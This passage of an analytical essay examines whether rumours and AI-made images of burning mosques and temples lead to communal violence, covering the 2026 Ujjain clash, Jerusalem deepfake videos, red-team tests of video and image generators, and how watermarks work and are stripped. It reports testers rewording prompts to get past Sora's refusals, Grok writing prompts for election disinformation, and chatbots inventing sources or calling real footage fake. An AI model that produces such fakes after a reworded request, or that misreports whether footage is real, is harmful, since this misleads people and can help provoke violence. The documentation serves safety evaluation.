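If rumours circulated in only 1,000 of those town-weeks, then 9.5% of the weeks with a rumour ended in a riot, compared with about 0.06% of the weeks without one, and a rumour would be an alarming sign. But if rumours circulated in 9,500 of the town-weeks, the rate is 1% with or without a rumour, so a rumour doesn't help predict a riot. Someone who studies only the 100 riots would find rumours in 95 of them in both cases.

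It is very hard to find out how many false reports lead to no violence. A reporter who arrives after a riot asks what people had heard, and somebody usually remembers a rumour, but nobody asks the same question in a town that stayed quiet. The recorded cases of rumours without violence tend to involve governments or well-organised activists, as with the videos of al-Aqsa in flames in 2024 and 2025, or the chain messages that Myanmar's civil society groups caught in 2017. Horowitz's control cases are a serious attempt to deal with this problem, but they are still places where a riot seemed likely, and most rumours presumably fade in places where one didn't.

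Bhavnani, Findley and Kuklinski (2009), in *Rumor dynamics in ethnic violence*, used computer simulation because observation "cannot readily answer" whether such rumours routinely survive. In the simulations, rumours that promote violence weren't inevitable. They could spread without leaders, but survived best when leaders held extreme beliefs. This shows that a plausible set of rules can produce many failed rumours, though the simulations don't measure what proportion fail in Uttar Pradesh or Punjab.

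### Attacks on refugees when Facebook went down

A better approach is to find something that changes what people see online for reasons unrelated to local tension. Müller and Schwarz did this in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2019) for Germany, where more than a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016. They followed 4,466 municipalities for 111 weeks and counted 3,335 anti-refugee incidents. They also counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and estimated how many residents of each municipality were active on that page.

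Attacks rose more in municipalities with many AfD Facebook users during weeks with many posts about refugees. Müller and Schwarz compare Bochum and Hannover, which differ by about one standard deviation in AfD Facebook use. The gap between the two cities' attack rates is wider in a week with many posts than in a week with few, by about 35% of the average attack rate. This is a correlation, so attacks could be prompting the posts, or both could be responding to the news.

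Internet and Facebook outages help show whether posts about refugees cause attacks or attacks cause posts. If attacks caused the posts, a Facebook outage would reduce posts but leave attacks unchanged. Müller and Schwarz found instead that the link between posts and attacks disappeared when Facebook went down across Germany, and also where local internet connections failed. The local failures might have worked in some other way, such as by keeping people busy fixing their connections. But outages didn't seem to affect attacks apart from their effect on social media, and areas with heavy general internet use showed no separate pattern. Posts about other subjects, including Muslims and the European Union, didn't predict attacks on refugees. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), the version in an economics journal, uses the same two kinds of outage.

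I find this convincing evidence that social media can spread hostility that ends in crime, but it applies less directly to riots over holy places. Two-thirds of the incidents were property damage, and only 534 were assaults. The posts mixed opinion, news and complaint, some of it presumably accurate. Müller and Schwarz themselves say that Facebook doesn't create attacks "out of thin air" but spreads sentiments that have other sources.

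A later study, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024), examined Germany's NetzDG law. From January 2018, the law allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to delete hateful posts promptly. The study found that anti-refugee incidents fell by 1% for each standard deviation of AfD followers per head in a municipality. In a separate comparison with 21 other countries, it estimated that Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds per year.

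The first of these effects is small, but it was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. Surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. The law seems to have made it harder for people who were already hostile to find each other, without changing anyone's mind. This fits Granovetter's example of the second person better than the idea that propaganda persuaded a population.

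Research in Russia found a similar pattern. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, examines VK, the country's largest social network. VK spread early through its founder's fellow students in St Petersburg, so it caught on sooner in their home cities, for reasons that had little to do with ethnic tension there. Greater use of VK led to more ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. Without existing hostility, the condition Horowitz lists first, greater use apparently made little difference. The effect was again larger for crimes with several perpetrators.

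### Who believes a rumour

If a false report can cause violence only where hostility already exists, the people who believe it should be those who already expected something like it. In *Rumor Has It*, Greenhill and Oppenheim (2017) surveyed people in areas of Thailand and the Philippines affected by insurgencies. Whether people believed a rumour depended on their worldview, how threatened they felt, and whether they had come across it before. The researchers found no evidence that education, income, age or gender mattered.

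This agrees with Banaji and Bhat's finding about prejudice in India. The role of prior exposure is more troubling for pictures, because it suggests that an image people dismissed could make a similar one more believable months later. *How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones* (2020), on the war in Syria, adds the influence of rival elites, who compete to define how civilians should understand the conflict. However, surveys like these measure belief, and most people who believe a rumour do not take part in violence.

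### The effect of one false picture

None of these studies isolates the effect of a single false image. The German and Russian studies measure months or years of exposure to a network or a page. The surveys measure belief, and the studies of Indian riots compare towns or states whose residents had, in many cases, heard the same news.

To test this directly, researchers would have to show a fake picture of a burning mosque to people in some tense towns and not in others, which no ethics board should approve. They could instead wait for a false picture to spread and compare towns that happened to be offline that day with towns that were online, but the German figures suggest they would learn little. In a typical week only a handful of the 4,466 municipalities had a severe internet outage, and the average municipality had 0.007 attacks a week. Even if the picture had no effect, researchers would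 expect only about 0.03 attacks in all the disconnected places combined. They could not detect a fall from a number that small, so for now any estimate of the probability that a single image will cause violence is a judgement.

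## Has AI-made imagery of sacred sites already contributed to violence?

Police in Ujjain say AI-made pictures and videos helped bring out the crowd that fought officers near the Shahi Masjid on 28 September 2026. They may well be right, but the claim rests on their word, and workers really were taking down part of the mosque that day. AI videos of Jerusalem's Dome of the Rock in flames angered several governments in 2024 and 2025, but no reported attack followed.

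### The dispute in Ujjain

The dispute began weeks before the stone-throwing. On 9 September the Madhya Pradesh High Court, the state's highest court, rejected two petitions against removing part of the mosque. The petitioners ran the mosque's affairs, according to *MP High Court allows partial demolition of Shahi Masjid in Ujjain* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *MP High Court Upholds Partial Demolition Of Ujjain Shahi Masjid* (Pahwa, 2026) reports that the court cited the nearby Mahakaleshwar Temple, where officials expect tens of millions of pilgrims.

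Hindus had also lost parts of holy places to the road widening. Nai Dunia (2026), a Hindi daily, reported that the city had already cleared the affected parts of 272 houses and shops and 12 religious buildings, including the Khade Hanuman temple, which was demolished on 4 September. This counts against the idea that officials had singled out the mosque, although a Muslim resident could fairly answer that the city was widening the road for a Hindu festival.

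Local Muslims had been holding a sit-in inside the mosque for more than two weeks, according to Sahil Online's *اجین شاہی مسجد انہدام تنازع* (2026), an Urdu report that draws on the news site Maktoob Media. The New Indian Express' *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (2026) reports that during the night of 27 September, the mosque's committee and Muslim religious leaders agreed to remove the required part themselves. The protesters went home, and the administration reportedly withdrew the earthmovers it had brought.

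Not everyone accepted the deal, and people who thought their own leaders had given in could be angry without seeing a false picture. A state leader of AIMIM, a party with mainly Muslim support, claimed in a video that some people had traded away the mosque to save their shops. The affected part has shops on its ground floor. Police allege that a group went to the house of the qazi, a Muslim religious leader, threw stones, broke glass and threatened to kill him.

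A few hours after the deal, women blocked a road about 5 kilometres from the city centre, and men gathered in a lane about 100 metres from the mosque. Police tried to get the men to leave. At about 9.30 several groups, mostly young people, began throwing stones from the narrow lanes, and police responded with tear gas and batons. Mehta reports that six policemen were injured.

Sahil Online describes the start of the violence differently. It says Muslims had kept watch for two days to stop the bulldozers, and violence broke out when somebody reportedly tried to advance on the mosque to begin the demolition. In this account, the crowd was reacting to something it could see. Both accounts could be true, but of different streets.

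The violence in Ujjain also doesn't fit the definition of communal violence well. The crowd fought the police, and the only religious figure whose house was allegedly attacked was Muslim.

### Which posts were AI-made?

Nai Dunia's *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026) has the best list of posts, based on what police found on Instagram and elsewhere. Jagran adds the claim about the whole mosque. JCB is a make of excavator whose name Indians often use for any earthmover.

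| Post, as police describe it | Date | AI-made, according to police? | How it compares with events |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call to gather at Chhatri Chowk, the square by the mosque | 27 September | Police don't say so | A request, so neither true nor false |
| A video asking people to reach the mosque at 2 a.m. | Not given | Police don't say so | A request, so neither true nor false |
| A video announcing that police have arrived with a JCB | Morning of 28 September | Police don't say so | Earthmovers had come, but had reportedly left overnight |
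| Messages that a JCB is demolishing the mosque and everyone should come | Morning of 28 September | Police don't say so | Work on one part began that day, but the committee's own workers did it |
| Posts claiming that officials are demolishing the whole mosque | Not given | Unclear | False |
| Reels comparing the Shahi Masjid with the Babri mosque | Not given | Unclear | A comparison; the plan was to remove only a part |
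| Fabricated reels and videos from two accounts | Not given | Yes | Police gave no description of the content |

The posts about where to go and when were ordinary ones that anyone with a phone could have made in 2016. The false claim about the whole mosque may have come with an AI picture, but Jagran mentions the claim and the pictures together without saying what the pictures showed.

Much depends on what the images showed. A realistic photograph of an excavator breaking into the prayer hall might have convinced people that the overnight deal was a trick. A stylised reel that put the Shahi Masjid beside the Babri mosque would have been more like a speech than a false report.

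### How good is the evidence?

Everything in the table comes from the police. Nai Dunia and Jagran belong to the same publishing group, so their agreement is weak corroboration. Maktoob Media saw copies of seven police cases, but the police had lodged all seven themselves, so the copies confirm only what the police allege. On 28 September Organiser, a weekly linked to the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS, published *Ujjain Shahi Masjid demolition Fact Check* (2026), which few of the protesters would have accepted as an independent check.

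The police also have some stake in this explanation. If people blame the trouble on a few young men with Instagram accounts, they will ask fewer questions about the decision to start work within hours of a deal that some protesters rejected. The explanation could still be right, but the police's stake in it is a reason to want to see the files themselves.

By 1 October, police had accused 34 people in eight cases, arrested 24 and got more than 100 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages blocked. They were still trying to establish who had made the inflammatory material and which accounts had shared it, according to Nai Dunia's *शाही मस्जिद* (2026).

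The court proceedings don't help answer this question because the two appeals before the High Court concerned the demolition, so the judges had no reason to examine the posts. The court closed both appeals on 28 September, the day of the clash, because the mosque's side and the city had settled, according to The New Indian Express' *Shahi Masjid case* (2026). *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Row* (Sam, 2026) adds that the court made the city's assurances binding.

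The riot would probably have happened without the AI-made content, though perhaps with fewer people. The sit-in, the split over the deal and the work on the building were all real. People had begun gathering at the mosque on Sunday night, and police say the crowd grew from about eight on Monday morning as news of the work spread.

The AI-made posts could have mattered most to people who couldn't see the mosque. Ujjain's police chief, Pradeep Sharma, said some of the young men had come from outside the city. They would have had only their phones to rely on when deciding whether to travel, and a picture of the building in ruins might have persuaded them to go. Police now hold the phones of those they arrested. If the phones show that their owners watched the fabricated videos before setting out, that would be much better evidence of the videos' influence than a list of posts.

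### How much of the mosque came down?

Officials said, correctly, that only a small part of the mosque was affected, but they made it hard to know how small. Mehta gives the district administration's figure of about 9 feet by 4 feet, or 36 square feet. Batta gives 160 square feet, including a minaret and a prayer room.

The gap may have arisen because somebody mistook the depths of a tapering strip at its two ends for the length and width of a small rectangle. In The Siasat Daily's *Minaret falls on mosque's roof during demolition work in Ujjain* (2026), a city engineer explains that the road needed 2.7 metres (about 9 feet) of the building at one end and 1.4 metres (about 4½ feet) at the other. A strip with those depths and an area of 160 square feet would run for about 24 feet along the street.

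Workers had removed about 5% of the marked section by Monday night, according to Free Press Journal's *Shahi Masjid Removal In MP's Ujjain Reaches 5%* (2026). On Wednesday the committee's workers took down two domes and the top of the minaret. A resident who had heard "9 feet by 4" could reasonably have felt misled. An AI image of the mosque without those domes would have been false on Monday but fairly accurate two days later.

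On Thursday 1 October part of the minaret fell onto the roof. The Siasat Daily reports a broken machinery belt and extensive damage inside, while Batta describes minor damage to the outer area. The city's chief administrator called it an accident and warned of strict action against anyone spreading rumours. Amar Ujala (2026), another Hindi daily, reports that Arif Masood, a state legislator from the opposition Congress party, asked how the minaret had fallen, demanded an impartial inquiry and wanted police to arrest people only on the basis of camera footage.

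The claim that officials were demolishing the whole mosque was still false, and the qazi said Muslims were still holding all five daily prayers there. But answering that claim with "only a small part" was now much less reassuring than it had been on Monday.

### The Jerusalem videos of 2024 and 2025

The Temple Mount Activists published their first widely reported AI video on 12 September 2024. It showed al-Aqsa Mosque and the Dome of the Rock burning. They posted it twice on X, and The New Arab translates the two captions as "absolute victory" and "speedily in our days".

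JNS translates what is probably the same Hebrew as the second caption as "Coming soon in these days." "Speedily in our days" is a stock phrase in Jewish prayers for the rebuilding of the Temple, while "coming soon" sounds like an announcement. A Muslim who read only JNS's translation would have had more reason to suspect a plan. The first caption is harder to defend as a prayer, since Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been using the same slogan about the war in Gaza.

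Hamas called the video a "dangerous escalation step" and part of a Zionist plan for the mosque. It told Palestinians to be ready to confront that plan.

The April 2025 video, in which the Temple replaces the burning Dome, drew the protests from Qatar, Jordan and the UAE described at the start. The Palestinian foreign ministry also condemned it, as "systematic incitement". By 19 April, the day of Qatar's statement about "plans", some news sites had gone further than Qatar. OECD's *AI-Generated Video Fuels Tension Over Al-Aqsa Mosque*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists ten articles, all with Arabic headlines. The video came from a small activist group, but one headline from that day attributes it to "the occupation", meaning Israel, and another presents the group's fantasy as Israel's plan for Jerusalem.

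As with the prints of 1929, other people showed the videos to a much larger audience as evidence of a plot. But the AI videos show the Dome on fire, whereas the prints generally showed it standing, so a Muslim viewer needs much less prompting to see the videos as a threat.

Neither JNS nor The New Arab reported an attack in response to either video. The OECD database might give a different impression, because it classes the April video as an "incident", its term for harm that has already happened. The software that writes the database's notes classed seven of the ten articles as describing an incident and three as describing a "hazard", meaning harm that might follow. It put two articles about the same warning from the mufti, a Muslim cleric, in different classes. Counting entries in a database like this to measure violence will give too high a number.

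It is hard to rule out that the videos had some effect. In September 2024 the war in Gaza was almost a year old, and Israelis and Palestinians were killing each other for many other reasons, so if the videos of the burning Dome had influenced one attacker, people might not have known.

People also had real events to worry about. The New Arab reports that more than 53,600 Israelis entered the compound in 2024, the most in over twenty years, and about 13,000 more in the first three months of 2025. It says they "stormed" the site, a word most of the visitors would reject. The video's makers had never hidden that it was an animation, and proving that it was one would have had no effect on those visits.

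The videos didn't tell viewers when or where to gather, which may help explain the calm. The 1929 campaign about the mosque ended with a day and a place to gather, and Jerusalem had few police that year. In Ujjain, people were also posting which square to gather in and at what hour.

### How common is AI-made content?

AI-made images were still rare on Indian WhatsApp a few years ago. In *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (2024), Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard studied viral messages that users in India had agreed to share with them, and found that generative AI had produced about 1% of them. Some of that content presumably made no false claim, so AI-made falsehoods were probably even rarer.

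That share is almost certainly higher now, because image and video generators have improved greatly since those messages circulated and far more people use them. Measuring the increase would require a new count.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, collected 1,326 AI-made anti-Muslim images and videos for its report *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025). In all, 297 public accounts had posted them on X, Facebook and Instagram between May 2023 and May 2025. The researchers searched for accounts that post this material, so their total shows that there is a lot of it, but not what share of Indian social media it makes up.

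The main themes in that collection were sexualised pictures of Muslim women, dehumanising images, conspiracy theories and stylised violence. Such pictures can do harm even if nobody mistakes them for news. If Bowman is right that people prepare for violence by circulating images of a dangerous neighbour, these pictures may make a later report about a temple or mosque easier to believe. This effect would be slow, so a study of one riot would probably miss it.

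Neither project was designed to count pictures of damaged shrines, so the number of false AI pictures of burning mosques and temples in circulation is unknown.

### Old footage with a new caption

Two false reports from the autumn of 2026 suggest that faking a desecration still doesn't require AI. In one, a video shared in September was said to show a 136-year-old mosque in Kolkata being demolished to make way for a temple to Rama. Anika K (2026), in *Does This Video Show a 136-Year-Old Mosque Being Demolished in Kolkata?*, found that the clip showed people vandalising a building in Bangladesh.

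Two months later, posts on X claimed that Hindu nationalists were attacking the Jamia Masjid in Ghaziabad, a city near Delhi. The posts also claimed that worshippers were trapped inside and many were seriously injured, according to a fact check by the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). The footage was real, but Anika K (2026), in *Is This a Recent Clip of RSS Members Attacking a Mosque*, traced it to a 2022 incident in Sarangpur, a town in the same state as Ujjain.

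Both stories spread between languages, and corrections didn't keep up. Anika K's English article on the Kolkata clip appeared on 23 September. Five days later, on the day of the clash in Ujjain, Mathrubhumi had to debunk the same claim in Malayalam. The Malayalam article on the Ghaziabad clip came first, on 21 November, but the clip was still going viral when Anika K wrote about it in English on the 26th.

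These cases fit Garimella and Eckles' finding that old pictures shared out of context were one of the main kinds of false image in 2019. Real footage is free and takes no skill to reuse.

Fact checks may overstate how much of the misleading footage is real, though. A fact-checker can quickly debunk an old clip by finding the original, but a synthetic video has no original, so the fact-checker has to rely on detection software or somebody at the site. Fact-checkers probably never publish corrections for some synthetic videos, which are then left out of the count.

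AI can also help a forger fool people who know the site, which old footage can't do. The Kolkata clip could fool people who had never seen the mosque it supposedly showed, but it would have failed in the surrounding streets, where everyone knows the building. To frighten people there, a forger needs a picture of their own mosque, with the right minarets and shops underneath, and an image generator can make one from a single photograph.

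Local people can usually go and look at the site, which should limit the damage. But in Ujjain police had barricaded the mosque, so a resident who doubted a picture on Monday morning could not have gone to check. AI probably adds the most risk where people know a building well but can't get near it.

### Real footage that people call fake

Once people know that AI can fake pictures of a burning mosque, someone responsible for a real fire can claim that the pictures of it are AI-generated. Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend".

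In the best-known test of the idea, *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed Americans reports of politicians' real scandals and then had the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen a video. That is mildly encouraging, but the experiments took place before anybody could make a convincing video from a typed sentence, and people may trust video less today.

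Denials could work better after a riot than in a survey, because each side already wants to disbelieve the other. A Hindu in Ujjain who had read that AI fakes caused the trouble would have had a reason to dismiss the next picture of a damaged mosque, even if it was real.

The authorities made this more likely by limiting who could film. They kept journalists out of the area from Tuesday morning. Nai Dunia reported on Wednesday that police had switched off all security cameras within 500 metres of the mosque, then reported on Thursday that more than 100 cameras and eight drones covered the same area. Police may have replaced other people's cameras with their own. A senior officer said photography and video were banned within 500 metres to stop crowds from disrupting the work or causing injuries.

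This may have reduced unrest, and police had reason to fear another set of inflammatory reels. But it left residents with official statements and anonymous posts, and hardly any independent pictures to check them against. Anyone who filmed the domes coming down and posted the video would have broken the ban and could also have been accused of spreading rumours.

A genuine video did get out on Thursday. It shows Muslims watching the work from a distance. There is a loud crash, and people begin to shout. The city's chief administrator confirmed the damage the same day, so nobody could easily dismiss the video as AI-generated. A phone video of the domes coming down on Wednesday would have been easier to dismiss.

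## What do AI systems do when asked to depict or verify an attack on a sacred site?

In 2025 journalists asked Google's video generator Veo 3 to show a crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple, and it made a realistic clip. Watchdogs tested newer systems in 2026, mostly with prompts about American elections, and still got many convincing fakes. When someone asks a chatbot whether such a picture is real, the answer is often wrong, especially before a fact-checker has published anything.

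### The burning temple

TIME's *Google's Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025) describes the crowd in the clip as Pakistani. The same test also produced videos of an election worker shredding ballots and of Palestinians gratefully accepting American aid in Gaza. Each video had noticeable mistakes. Several experts thought such clips could conceivably fuel unrest or violence if someone shared them with a misleading caption during breaking news. TIME didn't report a case where this had happened.

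TIME describes the building only as "a Hindu temple". If the clip showed a generic temple, it could have fooled only people who didn't know the temple it was supposed to show. The same was true of the old footage in the false Kolkata report of 2026.

Veo 3 blocked many requests, particularly ones about migrants or violence, and generally refused to show recognisable public figures. It also refused to make footage of a fictional hurricane, with the explanation that this "could be misinterpreted as real and cause unnecessary panic or confusion". That reason applies at least as well to footage of a burning temple, which could also provoke people to take revenge on their neighbours.

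In its technical paper on Veo 3, Google had played down the risk of misinformation, arguing that small errors marked the videos as fake and that the model's dramatic camera angles made realistic footage difficult to produce. TIME still got provocative videos with very little effort. The clips lasted eight seconds at most, and access cost $249 a month. Both limits soon mattered less, because in September 2025 OpenAI released a rival generator, Sora 2, as a free iPhone app that made ten-second videos.

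After TIME contacted Google, the company added a visible watermark to Veo 3's videos, but it was small and easy to crop out. Google also said that every Veo 3 video had always contained a hidden watermark called SynthID. At the time, the public had no tool for detecting it.

The experts disagreed about the remedy. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face wanted companies to build ways of telling synthetic images from authentic ones, though this depends on viewers seeing the mark that identifies an image as synthetic and caring about it. She also saw benefits in the technology, such as letting people make their own films. Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the only effective way to stop misleading videos was to restrict access to the models and pass laws that set safety requirements for them. Her proposal would also restrict people who want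 to use the models to make films.

### Newer models

Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, tested Sora 2 for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and sells services to AI developers. They asked for videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread online and got 16. Sora made 11 at the first attempt and refused the other nine, but it made five of those after the testers reworded the request.

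One of the four claims that Sora always refused to depict was that Israel had orchestrated an attack on a British synagogue to gain sympathy. Its filters may have responded to the violence or the conspiracy theory in this request rather than to the place of worship, and Rubinson and Chomnalez couldn't tell why Sora made some videos and not others.

The most detailed tests from 2026 come from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every image, video and audio tool the team tried produced convincing false content, including a picture of a raid on a voter registration drive that never happened. A fake picture of a raid on a mosque would show the sort of invented event that preceded several of the riots described earlier. The comparison isn't exact, though, because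 a filter for violence might block an image of a burning building but miss a forged memo.

The team repeated the image tests on six generators in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company. That company was apparently OpenAI, because ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons instead of realistic pictures. But Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

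A cartoon of a wrecked mosque is much harder to pass off as news than a realistic image. But it could still cause trouble if people misread its purpose, as with the 1929 cartoon of a Jewish flag on a domed building.

OpenAI's improvement may also have been narrow. Less than a week later, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator had made false images about candidates in the midterm elections in 80% of cases. The two teams asked for different things and may have tested different versions. Even so, a filter that works on images of ballot boxes may not work on images of temples.

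In December NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) found that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false stories about European leaders. A forger could now put a false report of desecration, like the one about the Babri mosque in 1990, under a respected paper's name without showing the mosque. Chatbots could also supply the text. A test covered by Sood (2026), in *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles*, found that the biggest chatbots could still write convincing fake articles and that ChatGPT was the easiest to manipulate.

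Other tools can fake damage to a real, named place. According to 404 Media's *Google Earth’s New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images*, a feature in Google Earth could make a specific place look as if a drone had struck it. Analysts use Google Earth to see how places change during a war or disaster, so such a fake could mislead the people most likely to check whether a shrine was still standing.

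It's hard to say whether the systems are getting better or worse overall. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of tests, with Midjourney the worst at 65% (CCDH 2024). NewsGuard reported figures of 80%, but its testers used different requests and, with Sora, tried again after a refusal. Measuring a trend would require putting the same requests to each new model, as the Brennan Center did for a few months in 2026.

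### Rules about deception, violence and public figures

The companies cited general rules to these testers, and none mentions holy places. OpenAI told Rubinson and Chomnalez that its policies "prohibit misleading others through impersonation, scams, or fraud", and also said that Sora would not produce violent scenes. Google said that Veo blocked harmful requests and results.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, took a different approach. Lawrence Norden, who worked on the Brennan Center study, described it to Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for making fake evidence of election fraud. Most of them refused because this would help spread disinformation. Grok warned that some of the material could lead to civil unrest, pointed out that election disinformation wasn't a disallowed activity,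 and wrote the prompts. Norden thinks it was referring to a list in xAI's published instructions to the model, which covers things like nuclear weapons and child sexual abuse. In a more recent run Grok no longer gave this explanation, but it still wrote the prompts.

The temple clip would be a difficult case under any of these rules. Whether a ban on deception applies depends on what the user does with the clip, which the prompt often doesn't reveal. A ban on violent scenes requires someone to decide whether a burning building counts if nobody in the picture is hurt. A list of forbidden topics covers only the topics its writers thought to include.

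Companies have paid more attention to famous people than to sacred sites. Sora and Veo 3 both blocked many requests for public figures. Columbia University's Tow Center asked six generators to show 15 well-known people at a protest and found that their practices varied. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself* calls the result a patchwork of restrictions. A famous mosque is about as recognisable as a politician, so a filter could probably identify one too.

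OpenAI listed "misleading generations" as a risk in its document on Sora 2, and Google said in its documentation for Veo 3 that testers had tried to elicit harmful outputs before release. These statements show that the companies looked for the problem. To judge the risk for a shrine, you would also need to know how many requests for realistic images or video of an attack on a named place of worship got past the filter, and how many requests from novelists and teachers it blocked.

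A company's products may also apply the same rule differently. In the spring of 2026, according to Ahmed, the slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only if it was labeled as fictional, and refused to remove the label. The faster version removed it on request. OpenAI had eliminated this difference by October.

Some systems alter a request instead of refusing it. When the Brennan Center asked a tool from the video company Runway for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, the tool drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. The testers gave the picture to Gemini, which added the ballots. This weakens the case for quietly altering a prompt, for example by leaving out the name of a real shrine, because the change delays a forger only until they try another company's tool.

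### How hidden watermarks and signed records work

Viewers can't reliably spot a synthetic picture by eye. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that American adults correctly identified about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, where guessing would get about 50%.

A hidden watermark is a pattern of changes to the pixels, too faint to see. In a simple version, the developer keeps a secret list that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel at random. The generator makes the +1 pixels slightly brighter and the −1 pixels slightly darker. To look for the mark, a detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by its secret number and takes the average. This average is close to zero in an unmarked picture, because the pluses and minuses nearly cancel out, and close to *a*, the size of the brightness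 change, in a marked one.

If the mark changes each pixel's brightness by *a*, and brightness typically varies by σ across a picture of N pixels, the mark stands out from chance by about *a*√N/σ standard deviations. In a hypothetical picture with a million pixels, σ = 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and *a* = 0.5, that is 0.5 × 1,000 / 50 = 10 standard deviations, which would essentially never happen by accident.

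| What happens to the picture | Score, in standard deviations | Can the detector tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | Yes |
| Somebody crops it to a quarter of its area | 5 | Yes, if the detector can line up the pattern |
| Heavy compression leaves a tenth of the change | 1 | No; about one unmarked picture in six scores as high |
| The generator never added a mark | About 0 | No |

SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed list, and Google says it designed the mark to withstand changes such as cropping. Any hidden mark still involves a similar compromise, since a stronger pattern survives more editing but is more likely to spoil the picture.

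The main standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that developed it. The program that makes a picture computes a hash of the file and puts it in a record with details such as the name of the tool. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash to see whether the picture or the record has changed.

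This is very good at showing that somebody has tampered with a file, but only while the record is attached. A screenshot creates a new file without the record. Messaging apps usually shrink and recompress pictures, which tends to discard the record and may weaken a hidden watermark. So the marks are least likely to survive in private chats like the ones that frightened villagers around Rainpada.

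### Why the marks often fail

Visible watermarks are the easiest to remove. Soon after Sora appeared, several companies began offering free tools for removing its moving logo. Rubinson and Chomnalez tried one, which took about four minutes and left a slight blur. The Brennan Center found that by October 2026 Gemini had stopped adding a visible mark to its images.

Many people ignore watermarks. In October 2025, three Sora videos about police pepper-spraying left-wing protesters drew millions of views with the Sora logo still on them, and many viewers seemed to believe they were real. 404 Media's *Real Footage Combined With AI Slop About DC* describes a video with 146,000 views on TikTok about the clearing of homeless camps in Washington. Google's watermark was in the corner, but the reporter had to scroll past many approving comments to find one that called the video fake.

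Some of the Washington videos mixed real and synthetic clips behind a person giving commentary. A hidden mark detected in such a video shows only that part of it is artificial, but a viewer could wrongly dismiss the real part too. If a crowd had actually damaged a mosque, a forger could deliberately discredit genuine footage of the damage by adding one fake shot.

Each company's detector also tends to recognise only that company's marks. Norden told Hendrix that OpenAI's tool won't necessarily read the marks Gemini adds, even under the Californian marking law that Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes. According to Compliance Week, some companies hadn't yet provided the public detection tools the law requires. A villager with a suspicious picture would have to try one detector after another. Even if none found a mark, the picture could still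 have come from an open model that doesn't add one.

OpenAI told NewsGuard that it also has internal search tools that can trace a video back to Sora with high accuracy, and these don't depend on a mark surviving. The tools might help police find out who made a video, but a resident deciding whether to join a crowd can't use them.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, made 20 Sora videos of false claims and removed the visible watermark from a copy of each. They uploaded both versions to three chatbots and asked whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated, which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version. They counted a refusal to answer as a failure.

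| Chatbot | Failed without the visible watermark | Failed with it | Said it couldn't detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT rarely mentioned this to users. Grok attributed one watermarked video to "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist.

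The visible watermark made a large difference, even though many human viewers ignore it. The chatbots usually cited it as evidence, and it also seemed to make them search more thoroughly for fact checks. Gemini could also recognise Google's hidden watermark, and in five tests it identified every image from Google's Nano Banana Pro generator after the visible watermark was gone.

Every video in the main test was synthetic, so a chatbot that labelled everything fake would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show how often these systems dismiss real footage, which they sometimes do. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that a Gemini model labelled genuine footage of a market fire as AI-generated, and continued to do so after the charity had published a correction. A similar mistake about a real attack on a mosque would help those responsible.

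Full Fact's trial was closer to what happens during a riot. From February 2026, its reporters put neutral questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing each fact check, when the chatbots had less information to draw on. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. The charity didn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

One of those errors concerned an arson attack in March on ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity in Golders Green, London. Grok misidentified an AI-generated image of burning ambulances as a picture of the real scene. Somebody who asks "is this real?" may want to know about the image or the attack, so a bare "no, it's AI-generated" could leave them thinking that nobody had attacked the ambulances.

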